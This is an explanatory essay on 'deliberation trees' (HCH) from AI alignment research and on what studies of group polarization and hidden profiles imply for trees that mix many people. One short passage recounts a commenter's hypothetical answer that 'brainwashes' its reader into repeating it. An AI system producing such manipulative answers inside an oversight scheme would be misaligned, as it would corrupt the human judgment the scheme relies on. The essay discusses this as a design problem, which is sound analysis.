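# Group polarization and dominance by persuasive participants in deliberation trees that mix many people

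## What a deliberation tree is and what changes when many people are in it

A deliberation tree is a procedure for answering a hard question. One person receives the question and can put subquestions to copies of people, who can put further subquestions to more copies, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. Each copy returns an answer to whoever asked, and the person at the top uses the answers they receive to write a verdict. Each place where someone receives a question and returns an answer is called a node. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, proposed the idea to define precisely what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

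Most versions of the deliberation tree are single-person trees, in which every node holds a copy of the same person. A mixed tree has different people at its nodes. It can draw on more people's knowledge, but it also has the usual problems of groups, where people defer to whoever sounds sure and don't share what only they know.

### Humans consulting HCH

The best-known definition comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, describes an imaginary man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

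Commenters pointed out that the definition looks circular. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does every copy, and no question gets answered. The process ends only if Hugh answers what he can and either splits the rest into questions that are smaller in some well-ordered sense or reports that he got nowhere. Where questions can loop, more than one set of answers fits the definition. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique meaning in such cases and that a designer would have to do real work to rule out the bad solutions.

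A tree with fixed limits cannot loop forever. The same commenter suggested one day of thought per person, ten queries each and ten levels. That makes about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of thought by one person. Christiano guessed that such a tree might start without calculus and reach general relativity, given the right person and some way to refer to material elsewhere in the tree. He added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter was less optimistic too, because a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

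### One question, two levels down

Suppose a city has to decide whether to allow a trial in which doctors infect paid volunteers with a dangerous virus to test a vaccine. Ana has one day to work on the question. She cannot settle it in that time, so she writes three subquestions. How likely is a volunteer to suffer lasting harm? How many infections would an earlier vaccine prevent? Is it acceptable to pay people to take a risk like this?

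Each subquestion goes to a copy of Ana. The copy considering harm asks three more copies what happened in earlier trials, how well the available treatment works and how much the hospital's screening would help. They report one serious injury per 2,000 volunteers, a treatment that halves the harm and screening that lowers it a little further (all these figures are invented). She combines their answers into "about 1 in 5,000, though it could be three times that". The copy considering payment asks whether volunteers would understand the risk, whether the money would mostly attract people who cannot pay their rent, and what the city would owe to anyone injured. She answers that payment is acceptable if the city guarantees lifelong care. Ana, at the top, reads three short answers and decides to allow the trial on that condition, without ever having seen the data from the earlier trials.

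Suppose the lower nodes go to other people, with a nurse from an infectious disease ward answering the question about treatment and a man who once lived on trial payments answering the one about money. Either person could change the verdict. If the nurse does, it is because she knows things that Ana does not. The man may also know more, or he may just weigh the same facts differently, and Ana has no obvious way to tell which from his answer.

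### What the tree is for

Christiano's earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, begins with the wish for a function that returns the right answer to any question. Anyone who had it could build a machine that computes the answer to "What should the machine do?" and does that. But finding a right answer is recursive, because it depends on other right answers. In the essay's example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the competence of the crew, which depends on each member of the crew, and so on into psychology. When Christiano later defined HCH, he called it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", while granting that it had plenty of problems.

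*Epistemology of HCH* compares HCH with an older ideal, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what a person would want if they had all the facts, time to consider every option and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. This ideal describes the property we want without explaining how to build anything that has it. HCH does provide a procedure, but someone still has to argue that its output counts as considered judgment.

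Nobody can copy a person, so an AI has to approximate the tree. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one way to train such an AI. A human expert answers a question with help from several copies of the current AI, and the AI then learns from the team's answers as it would otherwise have learned from the expert's alone. As this process repeats, the expert gradually becomes a coordinator of increasingly capable assistants. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that if the AI learns by imitation, the process tends in the limit toward HCH. It adds that whether the result is aligned probably depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and how they answer, a point central to trees that mix many people.

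The human part of such schemes still gets less attention than the machine part. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that the proposed methods for overseeing AI all ultimately depend on a person whose judgment can fail, and it treats as an open question which tasks can be usefully split into parts.

### Why use more than one person

The plainest reason is that a billion copies of Ana know no more about intensive care than Ana does, unless they can look things up. They also share her blind spots, and their judgments are about as correlated as judges' can be, so their agreement is weak evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a similar concern about AI research agents. Agents with the same training make correlated mistakes, so anyone who counts ten of their papers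 as ten independent pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

Bowkis and colleagues also note that the current protocols assume a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but that experts will disagree on some subtasks of hard tasks. A single-person tree returns the copied person's view at every node where such an issue comes up, which leaves the disagreement unresolved.

The other reason to include many people is that the city's decision binds people other than Ana, and her considered judgment, however good, reflects her own values. A tree that is supposed to represent a city, or everyone a powerful AI affects, needs some way to include more than one person's values.

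Four layouts do this, and they differ mainly in where one person can influence another.

- *Separate single-person trees.* Ana gets a whole tree of Anas, Ben a whole tree of Bens, and some rule pools the verdicts at the end. Ana and Ben cannot influence each other at all before the pooling. The price is size: a hundred people with the ten-level tree above need about 111 billion nodes.
- *A mixed tree with one randomly drawn person per node.* This costs no more than one single-person tree. People meet only in writing, through the questions they receive and the answers they read. Each of a hundred people would fill about eleven million nodes, so individual quirks have some chance to average out near the bottom. They have none at the top, where one person writes the verdict.
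- *Panels polled without talking.* Several people sit at each node, each answers alone, and a fixed rule such as the median or a majority vote produces the answer that goes up. This suits "how likely is lasting harm?" much better than "what should we ask next?", because five lists of subquestions have no median.
- *Panels that talk.* The people at a node discuss the question and return a joint answer. They can correct each other's mistakes on the spot, and they can also interrupt, impress and wear each other down.

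A designer can combine these layouts, for instance with panels talking near the top of the tree and single people working lower down. The copies might also be AI models trained to answer as particular citizens would, and the same layouts would apply.

### Does it matter that copies share interests?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the whole family of proposals, arguing that HCH is an infinite bureaucracy and that there is no reason to expect it to work better than finite ones. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, replied that Wentworth had overlooked two differences. Real people are expensive, so institutions have to economize on them. Real people also have different interests and values, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, whereas copies of one person have the same ones.

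Dai's case for the second difference came from economics. Theories of why firms exist and of where markets waste resources all assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the models, and it becomes puzzling why large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could be an independent contractor.

Wentworth thought the difference mostly irrelevant in practice. Organizations struggle to work out who contributed what, and Wentworth saw this as a problem of information at least as much as of selfishness. For example, people can learn from a price what a thing costs others, which is useful even if they share every goal. Wentworth also cited startups of about twenty people who were basically aligned with one another but still had plenty of coordination problems. People also tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and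 copies of a person who does this will do it too. Even when everyone has good intentions, an answer can also spread up a tree because it is persuasive rather than correct.

Another participant supported Wentworth with a story about a group house early in the pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. Then they began charging each person one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid that the person brought home, and most of the negotiating stopped, although everyone had trusted everyone else's honesty all along. Dai accepted the example and added that people with conflicting interests would also have had a reason to misstate the numbers. Dai said it was still unexplained why shared interests plus unlimited free labor would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organizations.

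For single-person trees the dispute is unresolved, and the evidence on both sides is thin, economic models against one person's work experience. For mixed trees it matters less who is right. If Dai is, mixing people throws away the main thing that was supposed to set HCH apart from a bureaucracy. If Wentworth is, the single-person tree already had most of these problems, and mixing adds the incentive to shade the truth on top. Mixing gives up something else as well. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher in the exchange, pointed out that a tree built from one model has to work out a good protocol only once, while a human organization has to teach its procedures to each new member. Wentworth, who conceded little else, accepted that one. A mixed tree is back to teaching everybody. (It does have precedent of a sort. A further participant remarked that the H in HCH could be a hand-picked team,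 and not necessarily the same team at every level.)

### Three things that groups do

Research on groups gives more specific warnings than the analogy with bureaucracy does.

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned. A panel whose members mildly favor the vaccine trial may strongly favor it after discussion.

A hidden profile is a decision in which the facts everyone knows favor a worse option, and people can identify the better one only by pooling what each knows privately. For example, five panelists may all have read that a vaccine looks promising, while each knows of a different injury in an earlier trial. If they discuss only what they have all read, they will approve a trial they would have rejected had they known about all five injuries.

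A status effect is the extra weight that listeners give a speaker because of rank, sex, education, confidence or how much the speaker talks. For example, a surgeon's view may prevail when a panel discusses whether payment exploits the poor, even though surgeons have no special insight into that question.

None of these effects requires people to want different outcomes, which supports Wentworth. But copies of one person avoid some of them, because they start without the differences in status and knowledge that people bring to a mixed tree. Copies have the same rank, sex and education, which removes most causes of status effects, though one copy can still sound more confident than another. Hidden profiles can arise among copies only when different nodes have read different things.

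### Merit and undue influence

People are in a deliberation tree to influence each other. The nurse, for example, should move the estimate of harm. A designer wants to limit only undue influence. Influence on a verdict is undue when it does not come from the quality of the reasons or evidence offered.

Answers to factual questions can be judged against a correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. The rate of serious harm is not quite crisp before the trial, but it does have a correct value, and a designer can test the tree on past trials whose results are known. If the panel's estimates get worse whenever the confident member speaks first, that member has more influence than the evidence warrants.

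No later result will settle the question "Is it acceptable to pay people for this?" As a substitute, political scientists who study organized deliberation use the full-consideration view, which is the view a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. If *A* is Ana's present view on a scale from 0 (forbid the trial) to 1 (allow it), and *A\** is her full-consideration view on the same scale, the closeness of the two is 1 − |*A* − *A\**|. This is 1 when the two views match and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

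Say Ana and Ben both start at 0.7, and a forceful speaker brings both down to 0.5. Ana's full-consideration view is 0.4, so the move helps her, raising her closeness from 0.7 to 0.9. Ben's is 0.9, so the same move harms him, lowering his closeness from 0.8 to 0.6. Measuring how far people move toward a speaker therefore cannot show by itself whether the speaker's influence was due. Closeness does not quite settle this either. If Ana moved only because the speaker was a surgeon, the influence was undue even though it brought her closer to her full-consideration view, and the same kind of influence may move her further away on the next question.

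A single-person tree is in effect an attempt to compute that person's full-consideration view, the view they would hold after thinking as long as they like. A mixed tree has one such view for each person, and these views may still differ. Disagreement at the end therefore doesn't show that the tree has failed, and unanimity on a question of values may be a reason to check whether a few participants dominated the discussion.

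Nobody can observe a full-consideration view, so researchers look at the arguments instead. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to the selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments, which is encouraging. It also finds that the association with the outcome depends on how argument quality is defined, so two designers who both reward "good arguments" could disagree about which speakers in the same discussion had earned their influence.

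## Choosing who deliberates together: group polarization

The designer of a deliberation tree has to decide who sits together on each panel. Later experiments support a weaker claim about group polarization than the early ones suggested, so the case against like-minded panels is weaker too. The later experiments also give a fair idea of when a panel is likely to polarize.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

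Research on group polarization began with Stoner's (1961) master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a riskier one with a much better payoff. In a typical dilemma from this research, an engineer with a secure but modest job gets an offer from a new company that may not last. Participants give the lowest chance of the company surviving at which they would advise him to accept. They answer alone, discuss the case and answer again. After discussion, Stoner's participants favored considerably more risk.

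Psychologists had expected a group to settle near the average of its members' views. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (Bem, Kogan and Wallach, 1962) used twelve dilemmas to test whether groups make people bolder, more cautious or neither, and many similar experiments followed. In early ones, people shifted toward risk after discussion, and the shift was still present in their private answers two to six weeks later.

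Groups sometimes shifted toward caution rather than risk. Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969), in *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, had 84 male students bet on which of two lights would come on. Some worked alone first and then in groups of three. When the more likely light came on 60 percent of the time and the other paid more, these students chose the risky light 51.6 percent of the time alone and 46.6 percent in groups. When the more likely light came on 80 percent of the time, groups tended toward risk instead.

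Moscovici and Zavalloni found the more general pattern in 1969. Discussion strengthened French students' favorable view of de Gaulle and their unfavorable view of Americans. A few years later, Myers and Arenson showed that groups discussing the risk dilemmas also moved further in whichever direction they already leaned. Brauer, Judd and Gliner write in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (1995) that there were more than 200 studies of the effect by then, and that it requires all the members to lean the same way at the start.

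Their own experiment found a modest shift from a single conversation. They formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues and had them exchange views in pairs. Afterward, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 14 (as extreme as possible), the students averaged 5.8 on the issues they had discussed and 4.8 on those they had not, adjusted for their starting positions.

*A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016) covers 126 effect sizes from 33 articles and finds an overall tendency toward risk. The size of the shift varies with culture, the task, how much members learn about each other's preferences, and how much the decision affects the people making it. Panelists in a tree mostly decide for other people, so results from people deciding for themselves may not carry over.

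A panel's verdict can also be more extreme than its members' views without anyone changing their mind. If each of three people has a 60 percent chance of voting for the vaccine trial, a majority votes for it 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). Zajonc and colleagues proposed that majority voting explains the risky shift, but their first experiment did not fit this explanation. To tell whether discussion polarized a panel, a designer therefore needs the members' private views from before and after the discussion, as well as the verdict.

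### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, collected such private views in Colorado. They recruited 63 citizens for ten groups, five in mostly liberal Boulder and five in mostly conservative Colorado Springs. To make sure the groups were like-minded, they asked recruits about their politics and had them grade well-known politicians as possible presidents.

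Each person first gave their opinions on global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples on an anonymous form. The groups then discussed the three issues and tried to reach a consensus on each, after which everyone filled in the form again. On all three issues, the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Opinions within each group had also grown more alike, even on the anonymous forms, so people were not just conforming in public.

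The experiment is small, and every group had to try for consensus before its members recorded their final opinions, which may have added to the shift in their views. It also had no mixed groups, so it provides little evidence of how much difference one or two members who leaned the other way would have made.

### Arguments and appearances

Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and found substantial evidence for two mechanisms, which can operate at the same time.

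One mechanism of group polarization is the exchange of arguments. Each person knows only some of the arguments on each side of a question, and their view depends on which ones they know. People who lean in favor tend to know more arguments in favor and are readier to mention them, so a panel that leans in favor mostly hears reasons to approve. Each member learns a few new reasons and moves a little further in favor. Experimenters have produced this shift by showing people the other members' arguments but not their positions.

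The other works through comparison. Many people like to think they have a little more than average of some admired trait, such as boldness or concern for the poor. In discussion they discover that others have more of it than they had assumed. Each person shifts position to keep up, so the group's average shifts too. Experimenters have also produced this shift without any arguments or discussion, by showing people how others answered.

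The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, gives confidence as another cause of polarization. People become more confident when they learn that others agree with them, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions. Sunstein also notes that groups with a strong shared identity, such as Republicans or lawyers, shift more than groups of strangers. Identity can also determine the direction of the shift. In an experiment by Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), groups moved away from a rival group's position, toward caution when the rival was riskier and toward risk when it was more cautious. A panel might likewise move away from an answer labeled as the other camp's.

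For years psychologists disputed whether arguments alone were enough to polarize a group. Sanders and Baron proposed in 1977 that social comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make shifting easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that arguments alone could explain their results.

Evenly split groups can help separate the two mechanisms. Discussion should push the two camps further apart if comparison drives the shift, but bring them closer if arguments do, because each camp hears reasons it lacked. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two such experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which the camps moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This may be the most useful result in the older literature for someone choosing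 who sits on a panel, because it suggests that an even split not only weakens polarization but also brings opposing camps closer.

### A lopsided pool of arguments

Suppose five panelists are considering the vaccine trial. There are six arguments for it and two against, all equally strong. The two against are that a volunteer could die and that the money might tempt people who can't afford to refuse. These are obvious, so every panelist knows both. The six arguments for the trial are more technical, and each panelist knows only some of them. Each panelist's view is the share of the arguments they know that favor the trial, from 0 (forbid it) to 1 (allow it).

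| Panelist | Arguments for | Arguments against | View before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2, 3, 4 | both | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 5 | both | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Chloe | 1, 3, 6 | both | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| David | 2, 4 | both | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Emma | 3, 5, 6 | both | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The average view is 0.59. If the panelists tell each other everything they know, all five end up with six arguments for and two against, which gives each of them a view of 6/8, or 0.75. The panel is now more favorable than Ana, its keenest member, was at the start, even though nobody has pressured anyone or said anything false.

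The shift depends on who knows which arguments at the start, as well as on the lopsided pool. Suppose instead that everyone already knew all six arguments for the trial, but only Ana knew one of the two arguments against it and only Ben knew the other. The average would start at 0.94 and fall to 0.75 after discussion. Pooling moves people toward the balance of everything the panel knows. They become more extreme when the arguments they already share understate the case for their side, and more moderate when those arguments overstate it.

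### When it is reasonable to become more extreme

In the first version of the example, the panelists were right to change their views because they learned relevant things. There is no reason the average of five partly informed views should be better than one fully informed view.

This is even clearer for factual questions. Suppose three panelists start at even odds that a treatment works, and each then reads a separate trial that raises their estimate to 70 percent. Each trial multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together the three trials bring the odds to 343 to 27, or about 93 percent. All three panelists should therefore become much more confident when they share their evidence. If they had all read the same trial, they should stay at 70 percent.

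Repetition makes this difference harder to see. In the table's example, the four panelists who lean toward the trial might mention only their arguments for it, while David, who is undecided, mentions everything he knows. The panel would then hear 15 mentions of arguments for the trial and 2 of arguments against. Someone who counted every mention as a separate argument would arrive at 15/17, or 0.88. The move from 0.59 to 0.75 comes from new arguments, but the move from 0.75 to 0.88 comes from hearing the same ones again and is undue influence.

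Brauer and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this kind of repetition. Each student had fifteen one-minute meetings, on a fixed schedule that controlled how often they stated their own view on an issue and how often they heard someone else's. Each additional time students stated a view, their final position became about 0.09 points more extreme on the 14-point scale. Hearing an issue discussed more often had no reliable effect, but hearing about it from one more person added about 0.21 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Listeners seem to treat a new speaker as new evidence, which is sensible only if the speaker has independent reasons for the view.

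Repetition strengthened students' views most in groups whose members used each other's arguments. Across the sixteen groups that the researchers coded in detail, this borrowing correlated with the effect of repetition at 0.62, and at 0.54 after they controlled for argument quality. In a second experiment, they told some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid it. Repetition had a larger effect in the groups that borrowed, which suggests that people find it persuasive to hear their own arguments from someone else.

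Even a panel that never counts an argument twice can go wrong if the pool is missing some arguments. Suppose four more arguments against the trial exist and none of the five panelists knows them. With complete information the balance would be six to six, or 0.5, so honest pooling has moved the panel further from it, from 0.59 to 0.75. The panelists can't tell that these arguments are missing, but they can notice that everyone who contributed arguments leaned the same way, and trust the total less for that reason.

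Some questions push a group's answer in one direction regardless of who is in the group. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members and found that juries systematically set dollar awards higher than the median of their members' figures before deliberation. Sunstein reports that in 27 percent of cases the award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had started with. The researchers attribute this to arguments for a higher award being easier to make persuasively than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation could easily raise the figure in the same way when a panel decides what the city owes an injured volunteer. Mixing the panel would not help much, and a designer would do better to take the median of figures that people write down before they talk.

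### Groups that did not polarize

The largest experiment on seating took place on June 26, 2010, when AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people together in nineteen cities to discuss the US budget deficit. The organizers seated people at random by handing out shuffled cards with table numbers. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analyzed surveys in which 2,793 participants at 339 tables rated six policies before and after the discussion.

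People moved toward the politics of their table, but those who already agreed with their table moved no more than the rest. At a more conservative table, for example, everyone became more conservative. Participants filled in the last survey privately, so they had little reason to fake agreement. Among those who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to become more supportive of spending cuts, and conservatives of taxing the rich. Esterling and colleagues found the same overall pattern at a 2007 event on health care in California.

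This is strong evidence about randomly mixed tables and weaker evidence about like-minded ones. The statistical test was for a shift that accelerates as a table becomes more uniform. Even without acceleration, a conservative ends up more conservative at a conservative table than at a liberal one, so seating does affect the answer. Few of the tables were as uniform as the Colorado groups. The participants also had a full day, balanced reading material and a trained moderator who made sure everyone could speak, and the experiment does not show which of these mattered.

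There is some evidence that like-minded groups can avoid polarizing too. Esterling and colleagues cite a Finnish study by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) as showing that deliberative rules can protect small groups, including like-minded ones, from it. (Oddly, *Beyond Polarization* lists the same study among those in which deliberation makes polarization worse. The word has at least nine mathematical definitions, which can't help.)

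A laboratory experiment with real money had similar results. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe had people divide money between themselves and someone else, first alone, then in a group, and then alone again. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and decided either unanimously or by taking the median. *Deliberation and Polarization* (2026), evidently a later write-up of the same experiment, reports 216 participants and identifies the recipient as a local refugee organization. Discussion moderated the choices in every condition. Selfish people in mixed groups changed most, but like-minded selfish groups also became less selfish. Generous people in mixed groups kept slightly more for themselves than before.

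When the participants decided alone again, the effect disappeared. In Colorado, by contrast, people's private opinions moved as well. Most likely, the group made a norm of fairness hard to ignore without changing what anyone thought was right. If a node in a tree returned the group's choice, it would send a more moderate answer up the tree than its members would defend an hour later. It is hard to say whether that answer is closer to their full-consideration views, because people might be more honest in private or just greedier.

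*Beyond Polarization* instead examines whether people change places in the order of opinion. If everyone on a panel moves one point toward approval, the average shifts but the order stays the same. The study measures this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of people whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed, which equals 1 if nobody changed places. It covers two large online events run with Meta. In the 2022 event, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for a control group who only answered the survey twice. τ was lower for those who deliberated on 69 of 71 questions in that event, and on 41 of 44 in the 2023 event.

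The result is consistent but small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35 percent of pairs swapped order without any discussion, and 0.248 means about 38 percent. Most of the swapping therefore happens because people answer inconsistently when they take a survey twice. The figures on disagreement are more striking. In 2022 the spread of opinion grew on 28 of the 71 questions among those who deliberated and on only 2 among the controls. In 2023 the counts were 4 and 1 out of 44. With the same format, briefing and automated moderator, deliberation brought people together on some questions and drove them apart on others.

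Transcripts from 116 groups of American students at a third event cast some doubt on the argument-pool explanation. People moved toward the side that got more support in their group, including those who said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers justified their points with examples, but no stronger when they introduced new ideas. If pooling unfamiliar arguments were the main cause of the shifts, new ideas should have strengthened it. The finding doesn't refute the explanation, because it is only a correlation and a language model scored the novelty.

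*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could supply the arguments a group lacks. Groups of four students discussed Dutch climate policy in a chatroom, and an AI posted a message after every two and a half minutes of discussion. In one condition, it used a survey of more than 12,000 people to find a viewpoint missing from the conversation, then argued for it with evidence. In the other, it summarized the common ground and suggested a compromise. Most groups that received missing viewpoints became more moderate. Two of the four groups in the compromise condition moved further in the direction they already leaned, most noticeably one in which three of the four members had started out opposed.

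The experiment had sixteen students, and the researchers call the findings descriptive. The comparison still matters to designers because, in a lopsided group, a moderator who summarizes what people agree on repeats the majority's arguments and shows everyone which side has more support, even though such a summary seems harmless.

Studies do not show that deliberation always polarizes groups. Caluwaerts and colleagues (2023) reviewed eighty papers and found a roughly even split between increases and decreases in polarization, and an analysis of twenty-one deliberative polls found that they did not routinely polarize participants. Polarization is clearest in like-minded groups left to themselves. Deliberating in writing, as people do in many versions of the deliberation tree, does not reliably prevent it. Sia and colleagues (2002) found more polarization online when people could not see or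 identify each other, although Taylor and MacDonald (2002) found less than expected in a more realistic two-week online discussion.

### Seating a tree

A tree made up of copies of one person is the extreme case of a like-minded group. All the copies start with the same arguments, so at first they have no new ones to share. A tree of Davids from the table would stay at 0.50 and a tree of Anas at 0.67, and neither would reach 0.75 unless some copy found the missing arguments. But if one Ana thinks something isn't worth looking up, every other Ana will think so too.

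Copies may also polarize without hearing new arguments. Brauer and colleagues note from earlier experiments that thinking about an issue at length can make a person's view more extreme, even without discussion, because the person focuses increasingly on whatever fits that view. And when Ana reads answers from three copies who reasoned as she would have, she hears her own arguments from someone else. Repetition had the most effect in Brauer's groups under that condition, though nobody has tested this with copies. A cautious designer would have her treat the three answers as one opinion plus whatever the copies looked up.

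A mixed tree starts with a wider pool of arguments than a tree of copies of one person. If one person in ten knows an argument, there is a 90 percent chance that the person a designer copies doesn't, so that no copy starts out knowing it. A randomly drawn panel of five lacks the argument 59 percent of the time, and a panel of ten lacks it 35 percent of the time. Somebody in a large mixed tree will almost certainly know it, though that person may be at a node that is working on something else.

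Random seating also leaves some panels like-minded by accident. If 60 percent of a city leans toward the trial, about one in eleven five-person panels will have all its members on the same side, compared with about one in 160 ten-person panels. A tree with many thousands of small panels would therefore have many like-minded groups similar to those in Boulder. A designer can easily avoid this by asking people for their view first and seating some from each side on every panel. The experiments with evenly split groups suggest seating equal numbers from each side, at least near the top of the tree, where a single panel can decide the verdict. Equal seating gives a minority view more seats than its share of the city, which is fine for collecting arguments, but the final vote may need different weights.

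The argument-pool example assumes that everyone speaks and everyone listens, so it leaves out a drawback of mixing. Sunstein points out that low-status members are often quiet in mixed groups, so high-status members tend to dominate. A panel with a surgeon and a man who once lived on trial payments has more arguments to draw on than a panel of surgeons, but its members may not hear them. Sunstein suggests keeping some room for like-minded groups, where people who would otherwise stay silent are willing to speak, as long as the members also meet the opposing arguments at some point.

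A tree can do this in two steps. First, former trial volunteers discuss payment among themselves at one node and list every reason they can think of on both sides, without voting, while doctors do the same at another. Then a mixed panel one level up reads both lists before its discussion. The like-minded panels pass up arguments but no verdict, so if they have talked each other into an extreme view, less of it reaches the mixed panel. Nobody has tested the full arrangement, and it still depends on the mixed panel giving the volunteers' list as much attention as the doctors'.

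## Getting private knowledge and dissent into the discussion: hidden profiles

A panel with the right mix of people can still get a question wrong if its members don't share what only they know. The extreme case is a hidden profile, in which the facts all members share favor the wrong answer. Groups of people often get hidden profiles wrong, and so do groups of AI models. Requiring members to disclose facts before they argue helps AI models greatly. It probably helps people less, because they also judge new facts by the opinions they already hold.

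### How three judges can all prefer the worse candidate

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose a doctor to run the vaccine trial. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and Candidate B has three merits and six faults, all equally important, so A is better. But all three people know A's faults and B's merits, while each knows only two of A's merits and two of B's faults. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) use this distribution to illustrate the problem in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

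| Judge | A's merits | A's faults | B's merits | B's faults | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | B |
| Ben | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4 | B |
| Chloe | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6 | B |
| All three together | 1 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 6 | A |

Each judge knows of two merits and three faults in A, and three merits and two faults in B. If they vote without talking, B wins unanimously, and no voting rule can recover A from three votes for B. A parent node that asks Ana, Ben and Chloe separately and gets back only their verdicts can't recover A either, and may even take their agreement as strong evidence for B.

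Discussion gives them a chance to switch to A. Ana lacks eight facts, four merits of A and four faults of B, and she should switch once she has heard any three of them. If Ben and Chloe have a 40 percent chance of mentioning each fact they know, Ana has a 68 percent chance of hearing at least three. But Ben and Chloe still prefer B, and all eight facts favor A. If that lowers the chance of mentioning each fact to 20 percent, Ana's chance of hearing at least three falls to 20 percent.

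### Experiments with people

In the first such experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every member read all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each student read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, although the members together had every fact. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred before the discussion. Memory tests showed that discussion mostly preserved the students' distorted pictures of the candidates.

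*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. They also talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew.

Groups often fail to find the best option, but many succeed. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), groups of three to six people had up to 15 minutes to choose a professor from three candidates. Of the 44 groups in the analysis, 23 chose correctly. The successful groups were about the same size as the others and talked for about as long, so giving a panel more time may not help much.

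### Why groups miss the better option

The simplest cause is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each person has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all three panelists know comes up 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 40 percent of the time. On a panel of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 95 percent of the time, while the chance for a fact that one person knows is still 40 percent. Other members can also confirm a shared fact, and listeners then judge it more accurate and more relevant. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

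People can still miss the best option after every fact has been discussed, because they judge new facts in light of their first preference. They look harder for weaknesses in facts that contradict that preference than in facts that support it, so the contradicting facts seem less convincing on average. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt showed this in 2003 by having individuals form a preference from partial information and then read the transcript of an imaginary discussion that contained every fact. Few of them found the best option.

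The transcripts still imitated group discussion, with imaginary members confirming each other's facts. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reports one experiment that separated the effect of confirmation from that of first preferences, and another that dropped the conversational format. People still tended to stick with their first choice. From a comparison with real groups, the researchers estimate that almost half of all groups would fail even if their members exchanged every relevant fact.

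For this reason, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) treats the discussion of facts and the processing of facts as separate things to improve. Ordinary committees find it hard to improve the processing because their members arrive with opinions. A deliberation tree can avoid much of this problem by giving the pooled facts to a fresh copy of someone who has not yet formed a preference or seen anyone's vote. That copy is then in roughly the same position as Stasser and Titus's fully informed students. Nobody has tested this method in a tree, but it takes little effort and follows directly from the experiments.

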